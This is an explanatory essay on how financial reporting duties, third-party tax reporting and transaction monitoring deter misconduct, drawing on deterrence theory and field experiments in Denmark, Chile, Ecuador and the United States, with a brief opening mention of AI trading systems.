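# Financial reporting duties and transaction monitoring: how well they deter misconduct, and what they offer for overseeing AI in markets

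## What are financial reporting duties and transaction monitoring, and how do they deter?

Financial reporting duties are legal obligations to record information about money and pass it to someone else. For example, companies that sell shares to the public must publish their accounts, employers must tell the tax office what they paid each worker, and travellers must declare large sums of cash they carry across a border. Transaction monitoring is the continuous checking of payments or trades, by a firm or an authority, for signs of misconduct. Governments use both against tax evasion, fraud, market manipulation and money laundering (making the proceeds of crime look lawful). They expect people to cheat less when somebody can see what they do. How well this works depends on who sees it, what they do next and what the cheat stands to lose. The same factors decide whether such duties could restrain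 AI systems that trade or set prices, though nearly all the evidence so far concerns people and firms.

### Who learns what

The arrangements differ mainly in who ends up holding the information.

The most familiar financial reporting duty is the disclosure duty, an obligation to make information about one's own finances or conduct public. Someone thinking of buying shares in a supermarket chain, for example, can look up its profits and debts in its annual report online. In the United States, this duty rests on two Depression-era laws. The Securities Act of 1933 requires companies to register securities before offering them to the public. They must describe the business, provide information about its managers, and include financial statements certified by independent accountants. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and gave it the power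 to require regular reports afterwards. In its summary of these laws, the SEC says registration is meant to let "investors, not the government" judge whether to buy. The SEC requires the information to be accurate but does not guarantee that it is, and investors who lose money can sue if they can prove that the disclosure was false or incomplete.

Reporting to an authority keeps the information out of public view. For example, an employer reports each employee's wages to the tax office. This is called third-party reporting because the report comes from someone other than the taxpayer. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 extended the idea to banks. According to *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws*, published by the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), Congress required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, identify the people who made them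 and keep a paper trail. A bank files the same form for a restaurant's takings as for a drug dealer's, without judging whether the cash is suspicious. It adds up a day's cash before comparing it with the threshold, as FinCEN's *The Bank Secrecy Act* specifies.

Monitoring by an intermediary involves judgment. If a student's account starts receiving dozens of transfers from strangers and is emptied every evening, the bank's software flags the pattern and an employee reviews it. Usually the bank takes no further action, but sometimes it files a suspicious transaction report, a confidential report of a suspected crime, with the financial intelligence unit, the national agency that collects these reports. In the United States, this duty dates from 1992, according to FinCEN's timeline, two years after the Treasury set up FinCEN. Stock exchanges have a similar role. The 1934 Act requires them to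 have rules for disciplining their members, and they now monitor trading using audit trails, which are time-stamped records of orders and trades.

The drug trade prompted the international push. In July 1989 the leaders of seven large industrial countries and the President of the European Commission set up the Financial Action Task Force. According to FATF (1990), the task force also brought in eight other countries and within a year had produced forty recommendations for national laws and banks. The Austrian Finance Ministry's *Financial Action Task Force* puts today's membership at forty and mentions political pressure on countries whose rules fall short. Banks in Vienna and New York therefore now do much the same monitoring.

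Each arrangement relies on a different party to act on the information. Published accounts rely on investors who risk their own money. Reports to an authority need an official with time to read them. A bank that monitors transactions has to judge customers who pay it fees, and the authority sees only the small part of the information that the bank chooses to send.

### When cheating pays

Jeremy Bentham worked out much of the logic of deterrence in the eighteenth century, but economists then neglected the subject for well over a century. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, a reprint of a 1968 article) revived it by treating crime like any other economic choice. On this account, people offend if they expect more utility from the offence than from spending the same time and resources on something else. The theory attributes offending to differences in people's benefits and costs, without assuming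 that offenders have a special psychology.

For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, Becker's model comes down to a short comparison. Let g be the gain from cheating, p the chance that the authorities catch the cheat, and F everything the cheat loses in that event, including the gain itself if the authorities take it back. Cheating pays when

g > p × F

If cheating brings a gain of 100 and detection brings a total loss (F) of 400, a 10% chance of detection (p) makes the expected loss 40, and the cheat gains 60 on average. At 25% the expected loss equals the gain, so p must exceed 25% for honesty to be the better bet. Only the product of p and F matters here, so the break-even chance is 10% if F is 1,000 and 50% if F is 200.

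Attitudes to risk complicate this. Becker showed that people who dislike risk respond more to a 10% increase in the penalty than to a 10% increase in the chance of conviction, while people who enjoy risk respond more to the chance. Judges had long believed that the chance matters more. Becker quotes one, Lord Shawness: "Certainty of detection is far more important than severity of punishment." Two early studies that Becker cites, which compared American states on seven felonies, mostly supported the judges, and Becker concluded that criminals must like risk. *law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008), a survey of the field, raises another explanation. Offenders may care little about the distant future, so the eighth year of a prison sentence frightens them far less than the first. Either way, the studies covered felonies such as robbery and car theft, so they offer little support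 for claims about accountants.

The tax version of the model is closer to the subject. Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published it in 1972, and Sandmo, in *An Evasive Topic*, later went back over it and its critics. A taxpayer has a true income that the tax office cannot see, and decides how much of it to hide. If nobody finds out, the taxpayer keeps the tax on the hidden part. If the tax office does find out, it charges a penalty rate on that part, higher than the normal rate. Write t for the tax rate and θ for the penalty rate. Each hidden unit of income then gains t and, on discovery, loses θ, and the taxpayer will hide something whenever

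t > p × θ

This is the earlier condition for one unit of hidden income, and it does not depend on how cautious the taxpayer is. If the odds are good, even very cautious people would hide a little, because a small enough bet is then worth taking. Caution only affects how much they hide.

At a tax rate of 30% and a penalty rate of 60%, a person who hides 1,000 of income saves 300 in tax but must pay 600 if discovered. The chance of discovery would have to reach 50% to deter them, but Sandmo observes that realistic audit rates lie well below 10%. At 5%, hiding the 1,000 brings an expected profit of 270, so the model implies that almost everybody evades tax.

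Critics took this as proof that the model was wrong. Sandmo replies that taxpayers respond to the chance of discovery they perceive, which surveys suggest they overestimate. Some people would also feel shame if discovered, or a bad conscience even if they were not, and both act like an extra tax on cheating. The most important reply for reporting duties is that for most workers p, the chance of discovery, is much higher than the audit rate. Where the employer reports the wage to the tax office, an employee who understates it is "virtually certain to be discovered", so p is close to 1 and evasion is pointless. Small differences in who holds the information can therefore matter more than large differences in penalties. The model also treats discovery as equivalent to conviction, although a court may not accept the tax office's estimate of what the taxpayer hid.

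### Why penalties cannot do the work alone

If only the product p × F mattered, a government could save a great deal of money by catching very few offenders and punishing those few very harshly. Becker recognized that the simplest form of the theory has this implication, and pointed to England in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, where harsh sentences accompanied a low chance of capture. In the tax example, a 5% chance of discovery would require a penalty rate of 600%, so someone who hid 1,000 would owe 6,000.

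The offender may not have 6,000. A fine cannot take more than a person owns, so in the worked example someone with only 150 to lose, including the gain, will cheat unless p exceeds 67%. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1990) shows that when wealth varies, the best fine is generally below the wealth of the richest person and may be below the wealth of most people. Prison can raise F beyond what the offender owns, but the state has to pay for it and society loses the prisoner's work, so Polinsky and Shavell would exhaust fines before using it.

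Very high penalties can also weaken deterrence. As Becker noted, judges and juries may refuse to convict when the sentence seems monstrous, so a higher F can lower p. Very high penalties also remove the reason to stop at a small offence. If the penalty were the same for understating income by 1,000 and by 100,000, a taxpayer who had decided to cheat would have no reason to hold back. Economists call this missing incentive marginal deterrence. It requires penalties that rise with the harm, so most must be well below the maximum.

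Courts also limit the size of penalties, and the leading American case concerns a reporting duty. In June 1994, customs inspectors at Los Angeles airport found cash in the checked bags of Hosep Bajakajian and his family, who were flying to Italy. They told him he had to report any money above $10,000. He reported $15,000 for himself and his wife, but the inspectors found $357,144, and a statute required the sentencing judge to confiscate all of it. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected full forfeiture. The money was lawful, he was taking it abroad to repay a lawful debt, and he could have taken it out freely if he had declared it. The government had lost only the information that the money had left the country. The majority held that forfeiting all of it would be "grossly disproportional" to the offense and therefore an unconstitutional fine.

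Under this reasoning, a court that measures the penalty against the harm will keep F small, because one missing form does little harm. Yet the reporting duty is valuable because an occasional form exposes a trafficker or a tax evader. The majority stressed that Bajakajian was neither, which leaves room to punish such people more harshly. But prosecutors then have to prove the connection to the other crime, and the missing report was supposed to help them prove it.

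### What information changes

Since the penalty F has a ceiling, governments try to raise the probability of detection p, which depends on what the authorities can find out at a bearable cost. Becker thought that better police methods, from fingerprinting to computers, reduce the need for severe punishment, and that this might explain why sentences had become milder as policing improved. Reporting duties also make detection cheaper for governments, by moving the cost of collecting facts onto people who already have them. An employer, for example, already knows the wages it pays. Reporting is cheap for the tax office but not free for everyone else, and banks in particular spend heavily on it.

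Criminals can avoid records by using cash. Becker observed that the ratio of currency to consumer spending in the United States rose from 0.05 in 1929 to 0.08 in 1965, although the spread of credit cards and rising incomes should have lowered it. He attributed the rise to growth in illegal business, since cash leaves no trace, but presented this as indirect evidence. Two years after his article, Congress tried to close this gap with the $10,000 cash report.

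A record of this kind also raises p for many offences at once. The IRS, the US tax authority, describes reports under the Bank Secrecy Act as useful in criminal, tax and regulatory investigations, and the same record may help with all three. The duty to report also creates a new offence that is easier to prove than the underlying one. Polinsky and Shavell compare punishing a firm for storing chemicals in a bad tank with waiting until the tank bursts. Punishing the storage requires a smaller penalty, which helps where offenders have few assets, and the storage may be easier to prove. Failing to file a report is like storing chemicals in a bad tank. So is structuring, which means splitting a transaction into parts that each fall below a reporting threshold, and which Congress banned in 1986. A prosecutor who cannot show where the money came from may still be able to show that someone split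 it up to avoid a report.

More information helps only if it separates the guilty from the innocent, however. Suppose the authorities examine a person with probability p, wrongly clear a guilty person with probability a, and wrongly punish an innocent one with probability c. Honest people now face an expected penalty too, and what deters is the difference between their risk and the cheat's. With a fine of F, cheating pays when

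g > p × (1 − a − c) × F

Suppose again that the gain is 100 and the fine 400, but that among the people they examine, the authorities clear one in ten of the guilty and punish one in twenty of the innocent. The chance of examination must now exceed about 29% to deter, up from 25%. In this model, a wrongful punishment weakens deterrence as much as a wrongful acquittal. This matters for monitoring systems that produce many false positives, which are alerts or reports about lawful conduct. A false positive weakens deterrence in this way if an honest customer loses a bank account because of it, but not if an employee closes the alert in a minute.

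Some effects of disclosed information don't depend on the authorities. Investors who read bad accounts sell their shares or refuse to lend, customers go elsewhere, and voters turn against politicians whose published interests look improper. These losses are part of F, but no judge has to find them proportionate, so they can be powerful but also erratic. The public may punish a small embarrassment and ignore a serious fraud that takes long to explain. Records also provide evidence. An investor suing over a false prospectus can use the prospectus itself, and a prosecutor with a bank's paper trail depends less on witnesses. Keeping books also makes fraud harder. A firm that has to produce certified accounts needs staff who know its numbers and an outside accountant who asks about them, so a manager who wants to cheat must deceive or recruit more people. Becker's formula doesn't directly include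 this added difficulty, but the difficulty lowers the gain from fraud.

### What nobody measures

Reporting duties cover some things and leave out others, and people adjust their behavior in response. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard account of this problem. It considers a principal, such as an employer, and an agent who divides limited attention among several tasks. The principal can measure some tasks well and others badly or not at all. Rewarding a measured task makes the agent work harder at it but draws attention away from the others.

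Their running example is paying teachers according to test scores. Teachers will drill the skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing. Some will cheat. In 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was found to have given students answers to questions on the statewide tests to improve her own rating. A factory that pays by the piece similarly risks getting more output but worse quality and neglected machines.

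They proved a stronger result than the common belief that people game targets. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the reward should be for any other task that competes with it for attention. In some cases the best contract is a flat wage, even though good performance measures exist and the agent would respond to them. They also found that the principal can address the problem by restricting the competing activities directly, or by dividing the work so that one person does the measurable tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest.

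Applied to finance, the multitask argument implies that banks under pressure to file reports will file them, but will put less thought into each one if supervisors can count reports more easily than they can judge them. It also implies that misconduct will shift to areas that reports don't cover. Structuring is a small example, in which people change the size of their payments because the law measures size. But the argument has limits, because most reporting duties require true numbers and don't reward good ones. An employer can report a wage correctly without giving up anything else the tax office wants. The multitask problem is worst where a rule turns a report into a score.

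Another recurring problem is that reporters have interests of their own. An employer usually has little to gain from lying about an employee's wage, but a bank earns money from the customers it ought to report, an exchange earns money from the traders it ought to discipline, and a company that publishes its own accounts is reporting on itself. Holmström and Milgrom mention manipulated accounting figures as an example of a measure that an agent can change without doing the work. Fear of punishment can distort reports just as badly. A bank that expects to be punished for failing to report, but not for filing useless reports, will report everything doubtful, which is known as defensive filing. The accuracy of a report therefore depends on what the reporter would lose by an error in either direction, and this differs a great deal between an employer and a bank.

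### From conduct to penalty

Deterrence by information needs five steps. The conduct has to leave a record, someone has to turn the record into a report, a reader has to notice it, the reader has to act, and the action has to end in a penalty that hurts the person who made the decision. The p in the formula is the product of the success rates of these steps, each measured among the cases that got through the step before.

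Suppose that 80% of cheating leaves a record, 80% of those records lead to a report, half the reports are read properly, half of those lead to action, and 80% of the actions end in a penalty. Each share is at least half, yet p is just under 13%. If F is 400, the expected loss is about 51, so somebody who stands to gain 100 would cheat. If a new law made reporting perfect, the expected loss would rise only to 64, and the same person would still cheat. If the government instead kept the old law and hired enough people to read every report properly, the expected loss would reach 102, just enough to make cheating unprofitable. Because p is the product of these shares, it is zero if any one of them is zero.

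In practice, the chain can break at different links. Cash breaks the first because it leaves no record, and structuring breaks the second. A report may reach an office that has no time for it. An investor who sees that something is wrong may find it cheapest to sell quietly, which protects the investor but warns nobody. One way the last link can fail came up in the Bajakajian case. The forfeiture law reached only people who were themselves convicted of the reporting offence, so an owner who sent cash with a courier could keep it if the courier alone had failed to file. The dissenting U.S. Supreme Court justices worried that drug kingpins would do this. The majority replied that prosecutors would surely investigate who really owned the money, so its answer depended on an earlier link holding.

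Deterrence also depends on whether people expect to be penalized. An employee who knows that the employer has already reported their wages has reason to expect that a false figure would be caught. A confidential report about a bank customer may raise the real chance of arrest without changing the customer's own estimate of it. In that case, the report helps the police catch an offender but does not discourage the offence.

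## Does reporting by third parties stop people and firms from hiding income?

Tax offices can test this on a large scale by auditing people at random and comparing what each person declared with what an inspector finds. Ordinary audits target returns that look suspicious, so they reveal little about what everyone else hides. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes such a test, run with the Danish tax authority on a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. Inspectors thoroughly audited half of them without warning and did not audit the other half, whatever their returns contained.

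The audits found little evasion overall, about 1.8% of all the income that people reported, according to the 2010 working-paper version by Kleven and colleagues. Taxpayers hid about 0.3% of the income that an employer, bank or pension fund had also reported, but about 37% of the income that only they reported. The total was small because third parties reported 95% of all income. These figures cover only the evasion that inspectors could find, and inspectors probably missed more of the self-reported income, which leaves fewer traces.

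Honesty or shame is unlikely to explain why Danes hid so little of the income that third parties report, because they hid a share more than a hundred times larger of the income that nobody else reports. The researchers also used sex, age, marital status, church membership and place of residence as rough stand-ins for social attitudes. Some of these were correlated with evasion, but they mattered much less than whether a person had self-reported income and how much.

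Wages and business profits mostly belong to different people, and someone who resents tax might become self-employed for that reason, so differences between people might explain some of the difference in evasion. A second stage of the experiment helps a little, because it randomly varied people's audit risk. In 2008 the tax authority wrote to some employees that it would certainly audit their next return, and to others that it would audit half the people in their group. A third group got no letter. All of them had just received a return pre-filled with third-party information, so the researchers looked at what people changed on it. Letter recipients were more likely to adjust their income upward, and the threat of a certain audit had the stronger effect. People who had been audited the year before also declared more, and almost all of the increase was in self-reported income.

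### Why a report deters more than a rare audit

The simple condition for cheating, a gain larger than the expected loss, treats the chance of detection as fixed. Kleven and colleagues let it rise with the amount hidden. Let e be the hidden income, p the chance of detection, p′ the amount by which p rises with each further unit hidden, and s the surcharge as a share of the evaded tax. A taxpayer who is indifferent to risk goes on hiding income until

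(p + e × p′) × (1 + s) = 1

Here p is the risk on the last unit hidden, and e × p′ is the extra risk it adds to everything already hidden. Suppose a gardener whose clients pay in cash faces a surcharge of 100% and a chance of detection that rises by one percentage point for every 1,000 hidden. The gardener does best by hiding 25,000, which brings the chance of detection to 25%. If the chance were 25% regardless of the amount, the gardener would do best by hiding everything.

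For an employee whose wage the employer reports, the chance jumps to nearly 1 with the first unit hidden, so the surcharge hardly matters.

American figures follow the same pattern, although they compare kinds of income and don't come from an experiment. The IRS estimates that taxpayers misreport 55% of income subject to little or no third-party reporting, such as the profits of sole proprietors (people who run a business in their own name). They misreport 6% of income that third parties report, and 1% where the payer also withholds tax, sending part of the money to the government before paying the worker the rest. Withholding therefore seems to reduce misreporting more than reporting alone does, perhaps because the tax is already paid and the worker would have to lie to get it back.

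The latest IRS estimates of the tax gap, the difference between what taxpayers owe and what they pay on time, came out in October 2024 and cover 2022. According to Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, the gap was $696 billion, of which the IRS expected to collect about $90 billion eventually. Taxpayers who filed on time but understated their tax accounted for $539 billion of the gap. The IRS based the estimates on audits of 2014–2016 returns, adjusted to later filing patterns. An update due in autumn 2025 had not appeared when Johnson wrote, and the agency's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, had questioned how useful the estimates were.

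### What stops the payer from helping

An employer and a worker could agree to report a lower wage and share the tax they save. Henrik Kleven, Claus Kreiner and Emmanuel Saez argue that this rarely lasts in a large firm, according to a review on the development economics site VoxDev. A big firm needs accurate records to run its business. Its employees see those records, and its clients and suppliers hold matching ones. Any of them could expose the fraud, so it gets harder to sustain as their number grows. As an illustration, if each person who knows had a 1% chance of talking in a given year, perhaps after a dismissal or a quarrel, ten people would keep the secret for the year about 90% of the time, and 500 people less than 1% of the time.

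Value added tax (VAT) gives trading partners a more direct reason to keep each other honest. Every firm in a chain of production charges the tax on its sales and deducts the tax on its purchases. Suppose that in Chile, where the rate is 19%, a sawmill sells planks to a carpenter for 100, the carpenter sells tables to a shop for 250, and the shop sells them to customers for 400. The sawmill owes 19. The carpenter owes 47.5 on the tables minus the 19 on the planks, or 28.5. The shop owes 76 minus 47.5, which is also 28.5. The government gets 76 in total, the same as from a 19% tax on the final price.

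The carpenter can deduct the 19 only with a receipt from the sawmill, and that receipt is evidence against the sawmill if it hides the sale. The carpenter gains from a high figure and the sawmill from a low one. The paper trail stops at the shop's customers, who can't deduct anything and so have no reason to ask for a receipt.

*No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz, 2015) reports an experiment run with the Chilean tax authority. In 2008 and 2009 the authority wrote to about 102,000 randomly chosen firms to say it had selected them for analysis and might audit them if it found irregularities. About 306,600 other firms got no letter. The median VAT payment in the main group of recipients rose by about 12%, and the effect wore off over roughly 15 months. A letter praising Chile's record of tax compliance and another about new features on the authority's website produced no such jump, so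 the threat of an audit caused the increase.

Pomeranz found that, among 133,156 firms that sold to both consumers and other firms, the letter raised the chance that a firm declared more consumer sales than a year earlier by 1.33 percentage points. For sales to other firms, the increase was 0.12 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Sales to other firms leave a paper trail, which makes evasion easier for an audit to find. If firms had been hiding equal shares of both kinds of sales, the letter should therefore have had more effect on sales to other firms. Apparently firms had little left to correct in those sales, because the paper trail had already discouraged them from cheating.

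This helps with the doubt about Denmark because it compares two kinds of sales by the same firm, so differences in honesty between owners can't explain the result. Firms might have read the letter as a warning about consumer sales in particular, but Pomeranz saw no sign of that when she interviewed firms' representatives about the text beforehand. Smaller firms responded more strongly, which fits the argument about keeping secrets. But they also sell more to consumers, which Pomeranz very cautiously estimates accounts for almost two-thirds of the difference in response.

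The paper trail still needed someone to check it, since most Chilean firms kept handwritten books that the tax authority saw only during an audit. In a second experiment, Pomeranz looked at 5,600 very small, mostly rural firms whose returns suggested evasion, and the authority warned a random half of an upcoming audit. Because of delays and an earthquake, inspectors reached only about 27% of them, but they recorded those firms' trading partners. Suppliers of the warned firms became about 4 percentage points more likely to increase their VAT payments, with no change among clients. A firm that expects an inspector wants receipts for its purchases, and a supplier that issues a receipt has to declare the sale. The warned firms were already part of the VAT system and had probably evaded anyway, until the warning made a check likely.

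### When only half the calculation is visible

Tax on profit depends on revenue and costs, and third parties usually report more of a company's revenue than of its costs. In 2011 and 2012, Ecuador's tax authority used such reports on a large scale for the first time. It added up the revenue that client firms, card companies, customs and banks had reported for each company, and emailed almost 8,000 notices to companies that had declared less. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studies how the companies responded.

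Only 11% to 19% of companies filed an amended return, depending on the round of notices, and those with large discrepancies were no more likely to amend than those with small ones. Some notices never arrived, but the authority also had little power to make companies respond. Ecuadorian law let it prosecute a company for not amending only if it had delivered the notice by hand, which it could not afford to do for thousands of firms.

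When the notice stated the authority's calculated revenue figure, companies that raised their revenue did so by 93 cents per dollar of discrepancy, and more than a third of those that amended their returns matched the figure exactly. When the notice left the figure out, they raised revenue by only 36 cents per dollar, as if guessing how much the authority knew. Either way, they also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for each extra dollar of revenue, most often under "Other Administrative Costs". Taxable profit therefore rose by less than 4 cents per dollar of discrepancy, and at Ecuador's 25% tax rate the government gained about one cent.

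Some of those costs may have been real. Inspectors in Ecuador look for companies with suspiciously low profits relative to revenue, so a company that hides revenue has a reason to leave out genuine costs too. In 26% of returns, declared costs were below what third parties had reported. But 28% of the notified companies had originally declared no revenue at all, which is hard to explain by sloppy bookkeeping, and Carrillo and colleagues think the notices left most of the evasion in place. A full audit could separate real costs from invented ones, but the point of third-party reporting was to avoid paying for full audits. This is an example of Holmström and Milgrom's multitask problem, because firms respond to checks on one line of the tax return by cheating on lines the authority can't check.

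American small businesses reacted similarly to Form 1099-K, which since 2011 has given the IRS a yearly total of the card and other electronic payments each business receives. Slemrod, Collins and colleagues, in *Does Credit-card Information Reporting Improve Small-business Tax Compliance?*, singled out sole proprietors who declared receipts equal to the total on the form or slightly above it, which suggests that they were declaring little more than the IRS could see. The form raised the receipts this group declared by up to 24%, but they largely offset the increase with higher expenses, which no third party reports, so it raised less tax than the jump in receipts would imply. In the 2017 version of the study, 30% of the group filed a return declaring business income for the first time. The effect across all sole proprietors was fairly small.

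Congress has since narrowed what the form covers. Payment apps and online marketplaces originally had to report a seller only if the seller received more than $20,000 in more than 200 transactions. In 2021 Congress lowered the threshold to $600 with no minimum number of transactions, which would have brought in millions of casual sellers. The IRS postponed the change several times, and in July 2025 Congress restored the old rule. A dealer who makes 150 sales of $1,000 each on a marketplace therefore still triggers no federal form. The same law raised the threshold at which businesses must report payments to freelancers from $600 to $2,000, starting with payments made in 2026. The income remains taxable, but more of it is now income that third parties don't report, and Americans misreport more than half of such income.

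### Where the money goes instead

Income held in foreign bank accounts was long the easiest to hide, because foreign banks had no duty to report to the owner's tax office. During the financial crisis, the G20 group of large economies pressed tax havens into signing treaties to hand over bank information on request. France and Switzerland signed one in August 2009. According to the Financial Transparency Coalition's *The End of Banking Secrecy?* (2012), one of France's richest people then discussed with her wealth manager, in taped conversations, what to do about $160 million in two undeclared Swiss accounts. He thought leaving the money in Switzerland or bringing it home would be too risky, and suggested moving it to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay.

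Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, found the same response in data on bank deposits. Tax evaders moved their money to havens that had no treaty with their own country instead of bringing it home, and the havens that cooperated least gained deposits. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that most evaders did not respond at all and that the movement between havens was modest. The treaties had two weaknesses. A country could avoid them by not signing, and a tax office had to ask about a particular taxpayer, so it needed a suspicion before it could get evidence.

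Johannesen and Zucman therefore argued for automatic exchange, in which banks report every foreign customer without waiting for a request. The United States had already begun to demand this of foreign banks under the 2010 Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, turned the idea into a global standard, and the first countries exchanged data under it in 2017. More than 100 now take part, though the United States, which relies on its own law, does not.

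Tests of the new standard give better results, though the old weakness remains. Elisa Casi, Christoph Spengel and Barbara Stage estimated in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2020 that it had reduced foreign deposits in havens by about a tenth, and they found signs that some of the money had gone to the United States. The EU Tax Observatory, a research institute that Zucman headed, estimated in 2023 that households hid about a third as much offshore wealth from tax as they had a decade earlier. They kept about as much money abroad as before, but far more of it was declared. That estimate depends on assumptions about how much people hid before anybody collected the data, so the fall is more certain than its size.

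The standard covers money in financial accounts. It leaves out real estate, for example, and did not reach most crypto-assets, digital tokens such as Bitcoin that people can hold without a bank. The OECD has written parallel rules for the exchanges where people buy and sell these tokens. Exchanges in the first group of countries, including most of the European Union and the United Kingdom, have had to collect customer data since January 2026, and tax authorities will start swapping the reports in 2027. Nobody can measure the effect on evasion yet, but two gaps are already clear. Countries are joining at different times, so evaders can move to those that have not joined yet, and a person who keeps tokens in a private wallet and trades directly with someone else has no intermediary to report the trade.

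The United States started with its own form, on which crypto brokers report customers' sales from 2025 onward. For 2025 sales, brokers had to report what a customer received but not what the customer had paid, so a customer could still exaggerate the purchase price to shrink the taxable gain, much as companies in Ecuador raised the costs they reported. Brokers must also report the purchase price of assets that customers buy from 2026 onward. In April 2025 Congress repealed a rule that would have extended the reporting duty to decentralized exchanges, where software matches traders without a conventional broker holding their assets.

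### Conditions for success

Third-party reporting works best for income like wages from a large company. The employer has little to gain from reporting a false figure, and the tax office needs almost nothing else to calculate the tax. A computer can compare the figure with the worker's return, the office has the power to collect any difference, and the worker can't easily earn the same wage through a channel that nobody reports. Most of these conditions are missing for a builder who fits kitchens for cash, and a law that requires one more form may change little if it supplies only one of them.

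Some governments have tried to create the missing conditions by holding lotteries in which shoppers' receipts serve as tickets, fining customers who do not ask for a receipt, or letting them deduct part of the VAT from their income tax. These measures give the last buyer in the chain a reason to want a record. Reporting on costs is harder to arrange, because a business may buy from hundreds of suppliers, some abroad or too small to report, and each gap lets the business invent an expense. Collection powers are even harder for a poor country to establish. In a research brief on Ecuador, Carrillo and colleagues concluded that third-party reporting alone was unlikely to help low-income governments raise much more tax. They thought it could become useful as reports covered more transactions and tax offices became better able to check the rest of the return.

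## Does publishing financial interests and ownership change conduct?

Tax offices use computers to compare employers' wage reports with workers' returns, but published information gets no such automatic check. When a company publishes its accounts or a senator discloses a share purchase, someone outside has to find the information, understand it, care about it and be able to respond in a way the company or senator dislikes. Shareholders can sell, voters can choose someone else and journalists can write a story, but each gains little from keeping one company or politician honest, so they may leave the reading to others. Publication can also change conduct before anyone reads the information, if people expect it to be read and improve their behavior in advance.

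### Company accounts

Before 1964, federal law required companies listed on an American stock exchange to publish regular accounts, but left out most companies whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers. That year Congress extended the duty to the larger over-the-counter companies, which had to register with the SEC, publish accounts, give shareholders proper information before votes, and disclose what their directors and executives owned and traded.

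Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, used abnormal returns to measure how investors valued the change. These are the share returns left after allowing for market movements and traits such as company size. The companies that the law affected most earned abnormal returns of about 3.5% in the ten weeks after announcing that they had begun to comply. Between the first proposal and the law's taking effect, they outperformed listed companies, which already had to disclose, by 11.5% to 22.1%. The 3.5% estimate is easier to trust because many other things move share prices over a longer period.

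Investors pay more for a share when they expect more of the company's money to reach them. Managers who must disclose the company's finances may waste less or take less for themselves, and the three economists could not tell how much of the shareholders' gain came at insiders' expense. This hardly matters for deterrence, since taking money from shareholders is the conduct the law targeted. A bigger worry is that the evidence is share prices rather than observed conduct, and prices may have risen partly because buyers felt better informed.

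*Required Disclosure and the Stock Market* (Benston, 1973) found no measurable benefit to investors from the 1934 Act's requirement that listed companies publish their sales. But most of those companies already published their sales, so the Act changed little for them. By contrast, the companies that responded in 1964 were those that had disclosed the least to investors.

Some companies leave a market rather than disclose. From 1999, companies quoted on the OTC Bulletin Board, an electronic market for small firms, had to file accounts with the SEC. Bushee and Leuz (2005), in *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation*, found that about three-quarters of the companies that had not been filing left the market, much as tax evaders moved deposits to havens without treaties. Companies that had filed all along gained because their shares became easier to trade. The rule therefore separated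 honest companies from secretive ones and from those too small to afford an auditor, but it reformed few of the secretive ones.

A study of mines gives the best evidence that the place of publication matters. American mine inspectors had long put each mine's safety violations and injuries online. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act required mine owners that file with the SEC to repeat the safety record in their financial reports. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners do not file. The inspectors' citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines. Labor productivity fell by about 0.9%, so the extra safety had a cost, which owners had apparently been avoiding.

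The information was already public, so the effect must come from who was now likely to see it. Christensen and colleagues suspect it was investors, who read financial reports but seldom visit a mine inspectorate's website. There are two reasons for some caution. First, mines report their own injuries, so part of the 13% fall could be underreporting, though citations, which inspectors write, fell too. Second, Congress acted three months after an explosion killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch, a West Virginia mine owned by a listed company, and the disaster may have put more pressure on listed owners than on private ones.

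### Trades by insiders and legislators

Directors, senior executives and large shareholders often know more about their company than the people they trade with, so the 1934 Act makes them report their trades in the company's shares. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, they had until the tenth day of the following month, so a purchase on 2 March could stay private until 10 April. The 2002 Act shortened the deadline to two business days. Brochet (2010), in *Information Content of Insider Trades before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, found that prices reacted more strongly to reports of insider purchases after the change, presumably because the news was fresher.

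Quick publication limits how long an insider can keep buying at a low price, but the insider keeps the profit on shares already bought. Cohen, Malloy and Pomorski (2012), in *Decoding Inside Information*, separated insiders who trade in the same month every year from those whose timing is irregular. The irregular trades earned abnormal returns of 0.82% a month, while the routine ones earned roughly none. Most of the data predate 2002, so they are weak evidence about the two-day rule, but they suggest that decades of compulsory reporting had not stopped insiders from profiting from what they knew. Prosecution for insider trading is a separate threat, and a public report makes it easier by recording the date of the trade.

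Members of Congress can learn about contracts, hearings and rescue plans before the public does. The STOCK Act of 2012 confirmed that the ban on insider trading covers them and required them to report trades above $1,000 within 45 days. The obvious test of the Act is to compare members' returns before and after 2012, but studies of the earlier period disagree. *Abnormal Returns from the Common Stock Investments of the U.S. Senate* (Ziobrowski, Cheng and colleagues, 2004) found that shares senators bought between 1993 and 1998 beat the market by about 0.85 percentage points a month. *Capitol Losses* (Eggers and Hainmueller, 2013) found that the portfolios of members of both chambers trailed the market by 2 to 3 percentage points a year between 2004 and 2008.

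*Do Senators and House Members Beat the Stock Market?* (Belmont, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2022) found no sign that members picked better shares than anyone else in the years after the Act. The Act can't be credited with that result if most members' investments were already doing badly in 2008.

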